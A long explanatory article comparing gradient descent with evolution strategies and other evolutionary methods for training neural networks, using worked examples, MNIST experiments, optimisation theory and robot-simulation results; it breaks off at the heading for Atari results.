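# Gradient descent compared with evolutionary search as ways of training neural networks

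## How a learner finds out which parts to change

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It multiplies its input numbers (such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph) by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights, and so on until the last layer produces the output. The number of weights, written d below, ranges from a few thousand in small networks to billions in large language models.

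Before training, a network's weights are random and its output is useless. Training changes the weights until the output is good, and it needs a number, called the objective, that measures how good the output is. The objective can be a loss, which training should lower, such as the size of the network's errors. It can also be a reward or fitness, which training should raise, such as the points a program scores in a video game.

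Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates for each weight how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The list of these d rates of change is the gradient. Evolutionary methods, inspired by natural selection, change the weights at random, run the changed network, and keep or favour the changes that did better. Engineers were already using such methods in the 1970s, and part of their appeal is that they need only a score for each changed network.

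### Credit assignment

When a neural network's output is wrong, gradient descent and evolutionary search both have to determine which of perhaps a billion weights to change, in which direction, and by how much. A chess player who wins after forty moves faces a similar problem, because the win alone doesn't show which moves deserve the credit. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, wrote about this in 1961 as the credit-assignment problem.

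A learner could divide the credit equally, giving each of a million decisions a millionth of it. That works when the decisions hardly depend on one another, but it can go badly wrong when they do. In the 1950s R. M. Friedberg tried to get a machine to write programs for a very simple simulated computer. The machine generated a random program of 64 instructions, ran it, and noted whether it had done its job, such as computing the AND of two bits. After a success, every instruction in the program became more likely to appear in the same place again. The machine learned a few extremely simple tasks, but it took about a thousand times as long as chance would have. Later versions were only a little worse than chance.

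The machine's learning method had two problems. It rewarded each instruction separately, although an instruction is useful only in combination with others. Also, changing a single instruction usually made either no difference or a very large one, so the machine had no gradual improvements to follow. Neural networks mostly avoid such abrupt changes, because a small change in a weight usually makes a small change in the output. But whether a weight should go up or down still depends on all the other weights.

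### What "blind" means

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, proposed in 1960 that creative thought works by "blind variation and selective retention", which means producing variations, testing them and keeping the ones that succeed. He called the process "fundamental to all inductive achievements" in a passage that *Universal Selection Theory* reproduces. Bickhard and Campbell, in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, likewise argued that this form of explanation is useful far outside evolutionary biology, where it originated.

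"Blind" has a narrower meaning here than it might seem. Campbell spelled it out in a later essay, which Lamas and Dressino (2000), in *La epistemología evolutiva en la obra de Donald T. Campbell*, quote at length. He set three conditions:

- The variations arise independently of the conditions that the learner faces at the time.
- Correct trials are no likelier to occur than incorrect ones, and no likelier at one point in the series than at another.
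- A later trial does not correct an earlier one, and makes no use of the direction in which the earlier one erred.

The variations are blind, meaning that they are not biased towards changes that will help, but some can still be more likely than others. For example, a method that adds small random amounts from a normal distribution to the weights produces small changes far more often than large ones. It is still blind because each change is exactly as likely as its opposite. If changing the weights in one direction would help, changing them in the opposite direction would normally hurt, and the method is equally likely to try either. The search as a whole still has a direction, because it keeps the variations that perform better and discards the others.

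Simonton's *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* describes a variant by three quantities: how probable it was before anyone produced it, how useful it turned out to be, and how much anyone knew about its usefulness beforehand. The third matters most when comparing training methods, because a blind search has to try a change to find out how useful it is, while a gradient gives a good estimate for any small change beforehand.

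One obvious objection to Campbell is that people rarely search blindly. A mechanic with a broken engine does not replace parts at random. *The Principle of Blind Variation*, an online entry that follows Campbell's 1974 work, answers that the mechanic's expectations are themselves remembered results of earlier trial and error. Lamas and Dressino report that Campbell himself weakened his claim about science by replacing "blind" with "unjustified", meaning that nobody has yet established that the new idea is true. This makes the thesis easier to defend but less informative. *Universal Selection Theory* concedes that one version of the thesis may be true by definition, since any step beyond present knowledge counts as blind. Gradient descent would be blind in that loose sense too, as nobody knows in advance where training will end up. But it clearly fails the third of the strict conditions, because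 all it does is follow the direction of error, so the strict sense is the one that can distinguish between methods.

### Four weights, worked through

A small example network has four weights, which start at (0, 0, 0, 0). Its input is (1, 2, 0, −1), and its output is the sum of each input times its weight, which is 0. The correct output, called the target, is 3. The loss is half the squared error, or ½ × 3² = 4.5.

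The gradient of this loss is (−3, −6, 0, 3). Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as the corresponding weight increases. Increasing the first weight lowers the loss, increasing the second lowers it twice as fast, changing the third has no effect (its input is zero), and increasing the fourth raises the loss. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. With a multiple of 0.1, the weights become (0.3, 0.6, 0, −0.3), the output becomes 1.8, and the loss drops from 4.5 to 0.72 in one step.

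A random change might instead be 0.1 × (1, −1, 1, 1). The output becomes 0.1 − 0.2 + 0 − 0.1 = −0.2, and the loss rises to ½ × 3.2² = 5.12. The learner finds out only that the change as a whole made the loss worse. In fact, the change to the first weight lowered the loss, the changes to the second and fourth raised it, and the change to the third had no effect. The learner can't tell this from the loss, which would also have been 5.12 if only the first weight had changed, falling by 0.2, or if only the fourth had changed, rising by 0.2.

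We could have predicted this result from the gradient without a trial. Multiplying each entry by the proposed change in that weight and adding the products gives −0.3 + 0.6 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.6, while the true rise was 0.62. The difference comes from the curvature of the loss and shrinks quickly as the step gets smaller.

A learner can estimate the gradient by trial alone, changing one weight at a time. Raising only the first weight by 0.1 gives a loss of 4.205, a fall of 0.295, which implies a rate of −2.95, close to the true −3. Doing the same for the other three weights gives −5.8, 0 and 3.05. This method, called finite differences, solves the credit problem for every weight, but it needs one run of the network at the starting point and another for each weight. Four weights therefore take five runs, and a billion weights take a billion and one. All of these runs must be repeated after each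 update of the weights.

### How backpropagation works and what it costs

The backpropagation algorithm computes the whole gradient without all those runs. It uses the chain rule of calculus. If A affects B and B affects C, the rate at which C changes with A is the rate at which B changes with A multiplied by the rate at which C changes with B.

In the four-weight network, the weights affect the loss only through the output. At the starting point, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output is the output minus the target, which is −3. The derivative of the output with respect to each weight is that weight's input, so the four derivatives are 1, 2, 0 and −1. Multiplying each by −3 gives the gradient, (−3, −6, 0, 3). Backpropagation computes the −3, called the error signal, only once for all four weights.

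The same method works for deeper networks. Suppose the sum now passes through a fifth weight, equal to 2, before it becomes the output. The output is still 0 and the loss still 4.5. The error signal is −3 at the output. Multiplying it by the fifth weight gives −6 just before that weight, and multiplying −6 by the four inputs gives (−6, −12, 0, 6) for the first four weights. The fifth weight's entry is −3 times the number that came into it, which was 0. In a full-sized network, the calculation runs from the last layer to the first. Each unit's error signal is the sum of the error signals of the units it feeds, each multiplied by the weight on the connection, and that sum is then scaled by how strongly the unit's output responds to a small change in its input.

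Computing the full gradient takes about three times as many multiplications as a forward pass (one run of the network from input to output), regardless of the number of weights. The forward pass uses each weight in one multiplication. The backward pass uses each weight in a second multiplication, to carry an error signal back across its connection, and then a third multiplication combines that signal with the connection's input to produce the gradient entry. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) similarly estimate in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* that leaving out backpropagation cuts computation roughly threefold, though their figure also covers leaving out the value function, an estimate of future reward that many learning methods have to train alongside the network.

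Backpropagation requires the computer to keep the intermediate results of the forward pass in memory until the backward pass has used them. It also requires every step between the weights and the loss to be a known calculation with a usable rate of change. Image classification meets this second requirement, but playing a video game does not, because the score comes from a game program whose inner workings are unavailable to the training method. Training then has to include some random trial, with the randomness added to either the network's actions or its weights.

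### Updating the weights from scores alone

The method that Salimans and colleagues used puts it into the weights. They call it evolution strategies, or ES for short. (The name also covers a wider family of older methods, but "ES" on its own means this one here.) Each round of ES changes the weights by the following rule:

θ ← θ + (α / Nσ) Σ Fᵢ εᵢ

θ is the list of all the weights. N is the population size, the number of altered copies of the network that ES tries in each round. For each copy i, from 1 to N, the algorithm draws a list εᵢ of d random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. σ (sigma) sets the size of the disturbance, so copy i has the weights θ + σεᵢ. Fᵢ is the score of that copy, with higher meaning better; where the objective is a loss, the score is the loss with a minus sign. Σ means adding up over all N copies. α (alpha) is the learning rate, which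 sets how far the weights move.

So every copy's random disturbance goes into the sum, multiplied by how well that copy did. The rule uses no information about the inside of the network or the game, yet it approximates the gradient. For a small disturbance, a copy's score is about the undisturbed network's score plus σ(g₁ε₁ + g₂ε₂ + … ), where g₁, g₂ and so on are the entries of the gradient of the score. To get the update for the first weight, we multiply the score by ε₁, divide by σ and average over many copies. The undisturbed score drops out because ε₁ averages to zero, and the terms with ε₂, ε₃ and the rest drop out because those numbers are independent of ε₁. This leaves g₁ times the average of ε₁², which is 1. The same goes for every other weight, so the sum tends towards the gradient as N grows. More exactly, ES follows the gradient of the objective averaged over the random disturbances,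 which is why it also works when the score changes in jumps.

A population of two shows how rough the estimate can be. Salimans and colleagues tested disturbances in mirrored pairs, so this example uses 0.1 × (1, −1, 1, 1) again, together with its opposite. (Real disturbances would not be built from whole numbers.) The losses are 5.12 and 3.92, and the rule gives (−6, 6, −6, −6) as the uphill direction for the score. The true direction is (3, 6, 0, −3). The estimate for the second weight is exactly right, by luck. The first has the wrong sign, the third should be zero, and the fourth has the right sign but is twice as large as it should be. A small step in this direction would still lower the loss. One can measure on a real network how large N must be before the errors average out.

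ES spreads easily over many computers because each trial returns a single score. If every machine has the others' random seeds (the starting values from which a computer generates "random" numbers), it can reconstruct all the disturbances itself and has to send the others only its own score. Methods that split up gradient calculations have to send whole gradients of d numbers each.

### Copying winners

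A genetic algorithm ranks the population, copies the best members with fresh random changes, and discards the rest. Given the mirrored pair above, it would keep the copy with the loss of 3.92, whose changes were (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1). That copy is better than its parent overall, but it includes a harmful change to the first weight and a pointless one to the third, which the algorithm keeps along with the changes that helped. ES would also use the worse copy's result, and its new weights are a weighted blend that need not match any copy it tried.

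The simplest version of keeping winners has a population of one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies* (Majid, Francois-Lavet and colleagues, 2021) calls it (1+1)-ES. One parent produces one offspring by random change, and the offspring replaces the parent if it is fitter and is discarded otherwise. The method also uses its success rate to adjust the size of the changes, making them larger if more than a fifth of the offspring succeed and smaller if fewer do. It never learns which direction to change in, so its trials stay blind in Campbell's sense.

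Another old method, CMA-ES, is harder to classify. It moves to a weighted average of its best candidates and adjusts the distribution of its random changes to favour directions that have done well. Later trials are therefore not strictly blind, though they are guided only by results from earlier trials that were. For a network with d weights, CMA-ES must store on the order of d² numbers to record how each weight's changes should vary with every other's. That is about a trillion numbers for a million weights, which is why its successes have been on problems of low to medium size.

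Methods that accept or reject changes get the least information from one trial, at most a yes or a no. ES gets a score, which also shows how much better or worse a copy was. Salimans and colleagues replaced the scores with their ranks so that one outlier couldn't dominate an update, though this loses some of that extra detail. Gradient descent with backpropagation gets d numbers, one for each weight, using about as much computation as three forward passes.

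### The two questions

An ES trial returns one number for one forward pass, while backpropagation returns d numbers for the computation of about three, so for a billion weights the gradient should provide over 300 million times as many numbers for the same computation. Salimans and colleagues give a reason to doubt that its real advantage is this large. They argue that the number of steps ES needs depends on the difficulty of the problem and not the size of the network, although theory suggests that it grows in proportion to d for general non-smooth problems. Their example is a simple linear model, much like the four-weight network. If the model receives every input twice, it has eight weights instead of four, but only the sum of each pair affects the output, so the number of directions that matter, the effective dimension, stays the same while d doubles. If large networks are like this,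 counting weights greatly overstates the gradient's advantage.

The other question is whether gradient descent differs in kind from natural selection or only reaches the same result faster. Campbell's conditions seem to imply a difference in kind, because a gradient step uses the direction of error and a mutation does not. ES makes the distinction less clear. Each of its disturbances is as blind as a mutation, but the more of them it averages, the closer its update comes to the gradient descent step. A living population also tests many variants at once, so it may have more in common with ES than with a lone parent and its single offspring.

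## Training a digit classifier with exact and with estimated gradients

To measure how good an ES estimate of the gradient is, we need a task where backpropagation can compute the true gradient. Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits that a network has to label from 0 to 9. ES has no practical use on this task, since backpropagation computes exact gradients quickly. Zhang and colleagues wanted to explain how ES had trained networks with more than a million weights to play Atari games, when many researchers had believed that evolutionary methods work poorly above about 10,000 weights.

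### A correlation of 3.9%

The network had 3,274,634 weights in four layers. Each update used a mini-batch, a random sample of 50 training images. ES made 10,000 disturbed copies of the network, with σ set to 0.002, and scored each copy by its loss on those images. Backpropagation computed the exact gradient for the same weights and images. Zhang and colleagues used the exact gradient only to calculate its correlation with the ES estimate, not to update the weights. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two gradients pointed in the same direction, and 0% that they had no linear relationship.

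The correlation between the ES estimate and the true gradient averaged 3.9% and hardly changed during the 2,000 updates. This corresponds to an angle of almost 88 degrees, where 90 degrees would mean no correlation. The network still learned to label 96.99% of the test images correctly, averaged over five runs. The same network trained by gradient descent for the same number of updates reached 98.69%, so ES got more than twice as many digits wrong (3.01% against 1.31%). Each ES update also took 10,000 forward passes, while backpropagation takes about as much computation as three.

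One reason such a poor estimate can be useful is that gradient descent doesn't follow a perfect gradient either. The gradient for 50 images is only an estimate of the gradient for the whole training set. When Zhang and colleagues drew two random mini-batches and computed the exact gradient for each, the gradients had an average correlation of only 39.04%. If the errors of the two batches are independent, each gradient's correlation with the full gradient is the square root of that, about 62%, which is still much better than ES achieved.

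### Gradient descent with noise added

Zhang and colleagues suspected that ES with a small σ was just gradient descent with random errors. To test this, they built a proxy for ES that needs no population. It computes the exact gradient by backpropagation, adds random noise, and updates the weights with the sum. They chose the size of the noise so that the sum correlated with the true gradient as well as the ES estimate did. For a correlation of 3.9%, the noise has to be about 26 times as large as the gradient.

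They then trained one network with ES and another with the proxy on the same sequence of mini-batches. The two learning curves were almost identical, even in their small rises and dips from one update to the next. The dips must therefore have come from the mini-batches, which were all that the two runs had in common, and the noise from the 10,000 disturbances had little effect. This is good evidence that the correlation almost fully predicts how ES performs here, but only for small disturbances. With a larger σ, ES increasingly optimises the average score of all the disturbed copies, and the weights that maximise this average can differ from those that maximise the score of the undisturbed network.

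The proxy is also cheap, so it can predict what ES would achieve with populations that nobody could afford to run. Zhang and colleagues ran it for 40,000 updates, 20 times at each setting:

| Gradient used | Test accuracy | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, from backpropagation | 99.11% | 0.10% |
| Noisy, 20% correlation | 98.99% | 0.11% |
| Noisy, 4% correlation | 98.39% | 0.13% |

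They concluded that ES would match gradient descent at a correlation of about 20%. The two differed by 0.12 points, which is unlikely to be chance with 20 runs of each, so "match" is slightly generous, but it is close enough for most purposes. They held the weights fixed and added copies until the estimate reached a 20% correlation, which took about 274,000 copies. A full ES run would need that many for each of 40,000 updates, or about 11 billion forward passes, compared with the equivalent of about 120,000 for gradient descent.

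### Where the 3.9% comes from

We can calculate the correlation from the number of weights and the number of directions tried, without training anything. Suppose that ES tests disturbances in mirrored pairs. For a small disturbance, half the difference between the two scores, divided by σ, is the slope of the score along the random direction ε:

slope = g₁ε₁ + g₂ε₂ + … + g_dε_d

The pair's estimate of the gradient is this slope times ε. As the previous section showed, the effects of the other weights cancel out of each entry of the estimate when ES averages over many copies. With a single pair those effects remain, and each of the other weights adds a random error typically as large as its own gradient entry.

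Let G be the length of the true gradient, so that G² is the sum of its squared entries. Each of the estimate's d entries has a mean squared error of about G², so the mean squared error of the whole estimate is about dG². Averaging over N independent directions reduces this to about dG²/N. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) prove in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that the exact value is (d + 1)G²/N for locally linear objectives.

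The estimate is thus the true gradient, of length G, plus an error of length about G√(d/N). In a space with millions of dimensions, a random error is nearly at right angles to any given direction, so the two form the short sides of a right-angled triangle and the estimate is its longest side, of length G√(1 + d/N). The alignment, or cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient, is the first side divided by the longest:

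alignment ≈ √(N / (N + d))

With millions of weights, alignment and correlation are nearly equal. The formula is roughly right even for the tiny network in the previous section. One mirrored pair and four weights give √(1/5), or 45%, and the pair worked out there had an alignment of 41%. The formula also explains why the correlation stays steady during training, since N and d don't change.

For larger cases the formula gives:

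| Independent directions (N) | Weights (d) | Expected alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3,274,634 | 3.9% |
| 10,000 | 3,274,634 | 5.5% |
| 137,000 | 3,274,634 | 20% |
| 274,000 | 3,274,634 | 28% |
| 589,000 | 3,274,634 | 39% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 | 0.1% |

The measured correlation of 3.9% fits 5,000 directions, not 10,000, almost certainly because the 10,000 copies were made in mirrored pairs. Zhang and colleagues describe their copies as independent draws and don't mention pairs, but Salimans and colleagues, whose method they were studying, always used them. At 274,000 copies the correlation was 20%, which is what 137,000 pairs should give, while 274,000 independent directions should have given 28%.

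Pairing uses a second run for each direction to cancel the part of the score that doesn't depend on the disturbance. Subtracting the average score of the other copies can cancel it without a second run. Kaya and Hashemi do this for language models, and in the layers they tested it halved the squared error for the same number of runs. On MNIST it should have raised the correlation from 3.9% to nearly 5.5% without any extra runs.

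ES would need 589,000 directions for its estimate to agree with a mini-batch's gradient as well as another random mini-batch's gradient does. In mirrored pairs, that is almost 1.2 million forward passes per update. For the same number of directions, the formula gives a much lower alignment in larger networks. In the last row, with a trillion weights, a million directions give an alignment of 0.1%, and ES would have to try about 1.5 billion directions per update to reach even the 3.9% of the MNIST experiment.

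### Reaching 99% and what it cost

Zhang and colleagues also wanted to reach 99% accuracy with ES itself, not just with the proxy. They made two changes. First, they gave each copy its own random mini-batch instead of giving all the copies the same one, so the population covered far more of the training set in each update. With 10,000 copies and 2,000 updates, this raised the large network's accuracy from 96.99% to 97.44% and made its learning curve much smoother, even smoother than that of gradient descent.

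Second, they shrank the network to 28,938 weights, less than a hundredth of the original size. For 5,000 pairs sharing a mini-batch, the formula gives an alignment of 38% in a network this small, ten times better than before. With 10,000 copies per update, the network still reached only about 98.7% accuracy, and doubling the training to 20,000 updates did not raise it above 99%. With 50,000 copies per update it reached 99%, which no evolutionary method had done before, as far as Zhang and colleagues knew.

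That population was larger than the number of weights in the network. The method of finite differences, which changes one weight at a time, would have needed 28,939 runs for each update, fewer than the 50,000 that ES used. The comparison isn't quite fair to ES, because each of its copies saw different images. The 99% result shows that ES can train a good digit classifier, but it doesn't show that using random directions saves computation for a network this size. Zhang and colleagues drew a similar conclusion, calling the extra computation "clearly unwarranted" where exact gradients are available.

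Besides running the forward passes, ES has to add up all the disturbances, each multiplied by its score. One of the attractions of ES is that each machine reports only a single number, but some machine still has to compute this sum. For 10,000 disturbances of 3,274,634 numbers each, the sum took about 90 seconds on the processor that Zhang and colleagues used, or about 50 hours over 2,000 updates.

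Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by splitting the weights into groups of up to 5,000 and letting each copy disturb only one randomly chosen group. The adding up then took 1.4 seconds, even with 50,000 copies. The accuracy matched that of the ordinary method with 10,000 copies, so the shortcut needed five times as many copies. Under the alignment formula, it should make no difference whether N copies each disturb all the weights or only one group. The paper doesn't report the correlation for this version, so it isn't clear why the extra copies were needed.

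### How the number of steps grows with the number of weights

Poor alignment alone isn't enough to predict how much longer training will take. Mathematicians have studied this question in zeroth-order optimisation, which means optimising a function using only its values, not its derivatives.

Such methods fell out of favour for decades. In *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, Nesterov (2011) explains that by the early 1980s, exact gradients took little computation for any function made up of differentiable steps. There was then little reason to avoid them unless the function came from old software that nobody could modify or the computer had too little memory.

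Nesterov (2011) analysed a method that draws a random direction, measures the slope of the function along it, and moves along that direction in proportion to the slope. This is ES with a single direction per update. For convex functions (bowl-shaped ones, with no separate dips to get stuck in), he proved that the method usually needs at most d times as many steps as gradient descent. Nesterov and Spokoiny (2015) give the same factor in the journal version. If the function has sharp corners and the method has to estimate slopes from differences between two values, the bound in the 2011 paper rises to d².

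This upper limit doesn't show whether the method is really that slow. Nesterov tried it on a test function that links each variable to its neighbours, so that every variable matters. At the finest accuracy he tested, ordinary gradient descent took 7,654 steps and the random method took about 31,000d, or about 4d times as many. That slowdown was as large as the theory allowed. Nesterov suggested that the 4 came from a cautious choice of step size.

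In *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013) studied a setting closer to neural network training, in which each step uses a different random sample of data. With exact gradients for each sample, the error after k steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. With two function values for each sample, it shrinks in proportion to √(d/k), where d is the number of parameters, so reaching the same error takes d times as many steps. They also proved that, apart from constant factors, no other method restricted to pairs of function values can do better across this class of problems, so choosing the directions more cleverly can't remove the factor of d in general.

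Both values in a pair have to come from the same data. With only one value per sample, the number of steps can grow with d², because a good score may come from either better weights or an easy sample.

With N directions in each step, Duchi and colleagues' bound on the number of steps is 1 + d/N times that of gradient descent, instead of d times. This factor is exactly 1 divided by the square of the alignment, so an alignment of 10% means a hundred times as many steps, and an alignment of 3.9% about 656 times as many. Each step tries N directions, so the total number of directions tried is (N + d) times the number of steps that gradient descent would need. A larger population saves steps, and therefore time if enough machines can work in parallel, but it never lowers the total computation.

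### Effective dimension

This theory doesn't fit the MNIST experiment. If ES needed 656 times as many steps as gradient descent, its 2,000 updates would have achieved about as much as three updates with exact gradients. Its 20 million forward passes would have been enough to calculate the gradient by finite differences only six times. Three or six steps on batches of 50 images would not train a network to 97% accuracy, so ES evidently did much better than the worst case.

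An ES update contains the true gradient plus noise. The gradient part lowers the loss just as a gradient descent step would. The noise pushes the weights in random other directions, and because the loss rises about as often as it falls along a random direction, the first-order effect of the noise averages out to zero. In directions where the loss curves upwards, though, a random push either way raises the loss on average, so ES has to take smaller steps to limit the increase. Where the loss is flat, a push of any size leaves it unchanged.

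The clearest case is Salimans and colleagues' example from the previous section, an eight-weight network that receives each of its four inputs twice. Raising one of the two weights on an input and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the network's output, so the loss is flat along four of the eight independent directions in which the weights can move.

If we adjust two settings, ES can train the eight-weight network so that its output follows the same course as the four-weight network's, with the same number of copies and updates. Independent random disturbances of u and v add up to a disturbance of u + v that is √2 times as large as either, so σ has to shrink by a factor of √2. (Salimans and colleagues say that it should shrink by a factor of 2, which seems to be a slip.) The update now changes both u and v, which moves their sum twice as far, so the learning rate has to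 be halved.

Under the alignment formula, however, the expected alignment for a single mirrored pair drops from 45% with four weights to 33% with eight. If we copied each input a thousand times, it would drop to 1.6%, but training would still go just as well. The formula counts errors in all directions equally, including those that don't affect the output.

The penalty therefore depends on the effective dimension, not on d. Suppose that the loss curves equally strongly in k directions and is flat in the remaining d − k. Including curvature in the calculation gives a penalty of about 1 + k/N instead of 1 + d/N. If k were 50,000 in the MNIST network, training with 5,000 pairs would take 11 times as many steps as with exact gradients, not 656 times as many. In real networks, directions range from steeply curved to almost flat, but flat directions still lower the alignment without slowing the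 training.

This explains how ES could do so well on MNIST, but Zhang and colleagues didn't measure the network's effective dimension. We can't infer it from the accuracies either, because MNIST is easy enough that gradient descent may have used many of its 2,000 updates to gain the last percentage point, which would make ES look less far behind than it was. A more direct test would be to train networks of different sizes on the same task with the same population size. Salimans and colleagues did something like this on Atari games with two sizes of network. The larger one did slightly better on average, which is hard to reconcile with a penalty proportional to d. But they compared only two sizes, and in those games the errors in the gradient estimate come from randomness in play as well as from the number of weights.

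The argument is also limited because duplicating inputs adds weights without adding anything for the network to learn. People usually build larger networks to do more, and a harder task may well bring more directions that matter. Zhang and colleagues warn that their MNIST findings may not carry over to other problems, even ones with a similar number of weights.

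## Evolution strategies against policy gradients on robots and Atari games

Backpropagation easily beat evolutionary search on the digit classifier because it could compute the exact gradient. It can't do that in a video game or a robot simulation, because it can differentiate the calculation that produces the network's action, such as a joystick movement or the force at each of a robot's joints, but not the program that turns actions into a score.

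Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with such tasks. The network that chooses the actions is called a policy, and an episode is one play from start to finish. At each of perhaps a thousand timesteps, the policy receives the current state (the screen, or the positions and speeds of the robot's joints) and chooses an action. The return is the total reward of the episode, and the goal of training is to find weights with a high average return.

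### Random actions or random weights

ES handles the missing gradient by trying random weights, while a policy gradient method tries random actions. The policy gradient method's network outputs a probability for each action, and the method samples one using those probabilities. After the episode, backpropagation changes the weights to make the actions that came before a high return more likely.

Suppose the four-weight network from the first section has to choose between left and right. Its input is again (1, 2, 0, −1), its weights start at zero, and the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns its output s into the probability of going right. At the start s is 0, so the probability is 50%. A random draw selects right, and the game gives one point. Backpropagation then calculates how fast the logarithm of that probability rises with each weight, giving (0.5, 1, 0, −0.5). (The logarithm corrects for the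 fact that likely actions get tried more often.) Adding a tenth of these rates to the weights raises s to 0.3 and the probability of going right to 57%.

The random trial only had to show which of two actions gets more reward. Backpropagation then computed how to change four weights to make that action more likely, and it left the useless third weight unchanged. ES would have had to find out by trial how each of the four weights affects the score. *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space* (Vemula, Sun and Bagnell, 2019) accordingly describes policy gradients as a mixture of trial and error for the actions and exact derivatives for the network. In Campbell's terms, only the trials of actions are blind, because the derivatives determine how a successful action changes the weights.

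Vemula and colleagues also proved limits on the number of trials for a simple task with one step per episode and one number to choose. Their limit grows with the square of the number of weights when the noise is in the weights, but doesn't depend on the number of weights when the noise is in the action. They then turned MNIST into a game in which the network guesses a digit and gets only a score for its guess. Noise in the actions did better when the weights far outnumbered the possible actions.

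### Why long episodes favour ES

The advantage of random actions shrinks when a single return has to be shared out among many of them. For an episode with return R and actions a₁ to a_T, the basic policy gradient estimate and the ES estimate are:

policy gradient: R × (∇log p(a₁) + ∇log p(a₂) + … + ∇log p(a_T))

ES: R × ε/σ

Each ∇log p is a list of d numbers like the (0.5, 1, 0, −0.5) above. If a simulated robot falls over after 1,000 steps, R is low and all 1,000 actions become less likely, although perhaps only ten of them caused the fall. The other 990 add random errors. Salimans and colleagues argue that when no single action has much effect on the return, the variance of the estimate is roughly the variance of R times the variance of the sum of the ∇log p terms. If the T terms, one for each step, are uncorrelated, their sum has T times the variance of one term, so when episodes are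 ten times as long, it takes about ten times as many of them to average out the noise. ES draws its disturbance once and keeps it for the whole episode, so T does not appear in its formula.

Evolution strategies (ES) were tested on the Atari game Pong with the network choosing an action at intervals ranging from every frame to every fourth frame. Shorter intervals mean more decisions per episode, but ES learned the game in around 100 updates at every setting.

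Policy gradient methods can reduce the effective length of an episode in two ways. Discounting gives later rewards less weight when judging an action. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps after the action counts for 37% of its value, and one 500 steps after counts for less than 1%. A value function, usually a second network, learns to predict future reward from the current state, so the method can judge an action by whether things went better than predicted. Both reduce noise but can introduce bias, because discounting ignores long-lasting effects and a bad value function credits the wrong actions. Salimans and colleagues say that discounting has been critical to success on Atari games, and they recommend ES for tasks with long episodes and long-lasting effects where no good value function is available.

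ES avoids the dependence on T but depends on d instead, as Vemula and colleagues' limits for the general case show. With noise in the weights, the number of samples grows at most with d². With noise in the actions, it grows at most with p²H⁴, where p is the number of values in each action and H is the length of the episode. If we ignore constants and the required accuracy, ES should need less data whenever d is smaller than pH², which is six million weights for a robot with six motors and episodes of 1,000 steps. The experiments below show that this estimate is far too favourable to ES. The limits are worst cases, and they don't allow for discounting or value functions. Vemula and colleagues' own tests on simulated robots did confirm the direction of the effect, since noise in the weights performed relatively better as episodes got longer.

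### What it took to make ES work

Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI ran ES on up to 1,440 processor cores, which exchanged only scores and tested disturbances in mirrored pairs. To save time, each core generated one large block of random numbers at the start and used random slices of it as disturbances. Using ranks instead of scores made the search less likely to settle too early on a poor solution. The method also kept shrinking the weights slightly, because a disturbance of fixed size has little effect on a network whose weights have grown large.

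Evolution strategies (ES) were unreliable until the networks were changed. On some Atari games, a randomly disturbed copy of a standard image-processing network tended to choose the same action whatever was on the screen. If every copy does this, few of them ever score, and ES has almost nothing to select. Virtual batch normalisation fixed the problem. Before training, the program collects a fixed set of game screens, then rescales the signals inside the network by their average and spread on those screens. This makes the untrained network respond to small differences between images, so the copies take a wider variety of actions and some of them earn points. A policy gradient method doesn't depend on this in the same way, because it draws its actions at random even when the network responds the same way to every screen.

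For the swimming and hopping robot tasks, Salimans and colleagues limited each component of an action to ten fixed levels, because small changes in the weights otherwise changed the robot's behaviour too little.

Episodes also differ in length, and cores that finish early have to wait. Salimans and colleagues therefore cut off episodes at a limit such as twice the average length. Allen, Raisbeck and Lee (2022), in *A Scalable Finite Difference Method for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this biases the estimate because it ignores part of the longest episodes. In walking tasks, those are often the episodes in which the robot stayed upright.

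### Results on simulated robots

Salimans and colleagues used robot tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo to compare ES with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. Both methods trained the same small networks, with two hidden layers of 64 units. TRPO ran for 5 million timesteps, and the researchers measured how many timesteps ES needed to make the same progress, averaged over six runs. The table gives ES's timesteps divided by TRPO's, so numbers below 1 mean that ES needed less data.

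| Task | 25% of TRPO's progress | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Swimmer | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 0.46 | 0.48 | 1.23 |
| Hopper | 0.53 | 3.64 | 6.94 |
| Walker2d | 0.41 | 5.69 | 7.88 |

On all six tasks, ES needed less data than TRPO to make the first quarter of TRPO's progress. It then fell far behind on Hopper and Walker2d, where the robot has to balance on one or two legs. On Walker2d, it needed 37.9 million timesteps to match what TRPO did in 4.8 million.

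The result that drew the most attention was the speed of ES on the 3D Humanoid task, in which a simulated human figure learns to walk. One 18-core machine running ES took about 11 hours to reach a score of 6,000, and 1,440 cores took 10 minutes (both medians of seven runs). Existing reinforcement learning methods took about a day. Using 80 times as many cores made ES about 66 times faster, so the total computing time rose from 197 to 240 core-hours.

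A score of 6,000 is less impressive than it sounds, because the task gives 5 points per timestep for not falling over. A figure that stands still for the full 1,000 timesteps scores nearly 5,000.

### Results on Atari games

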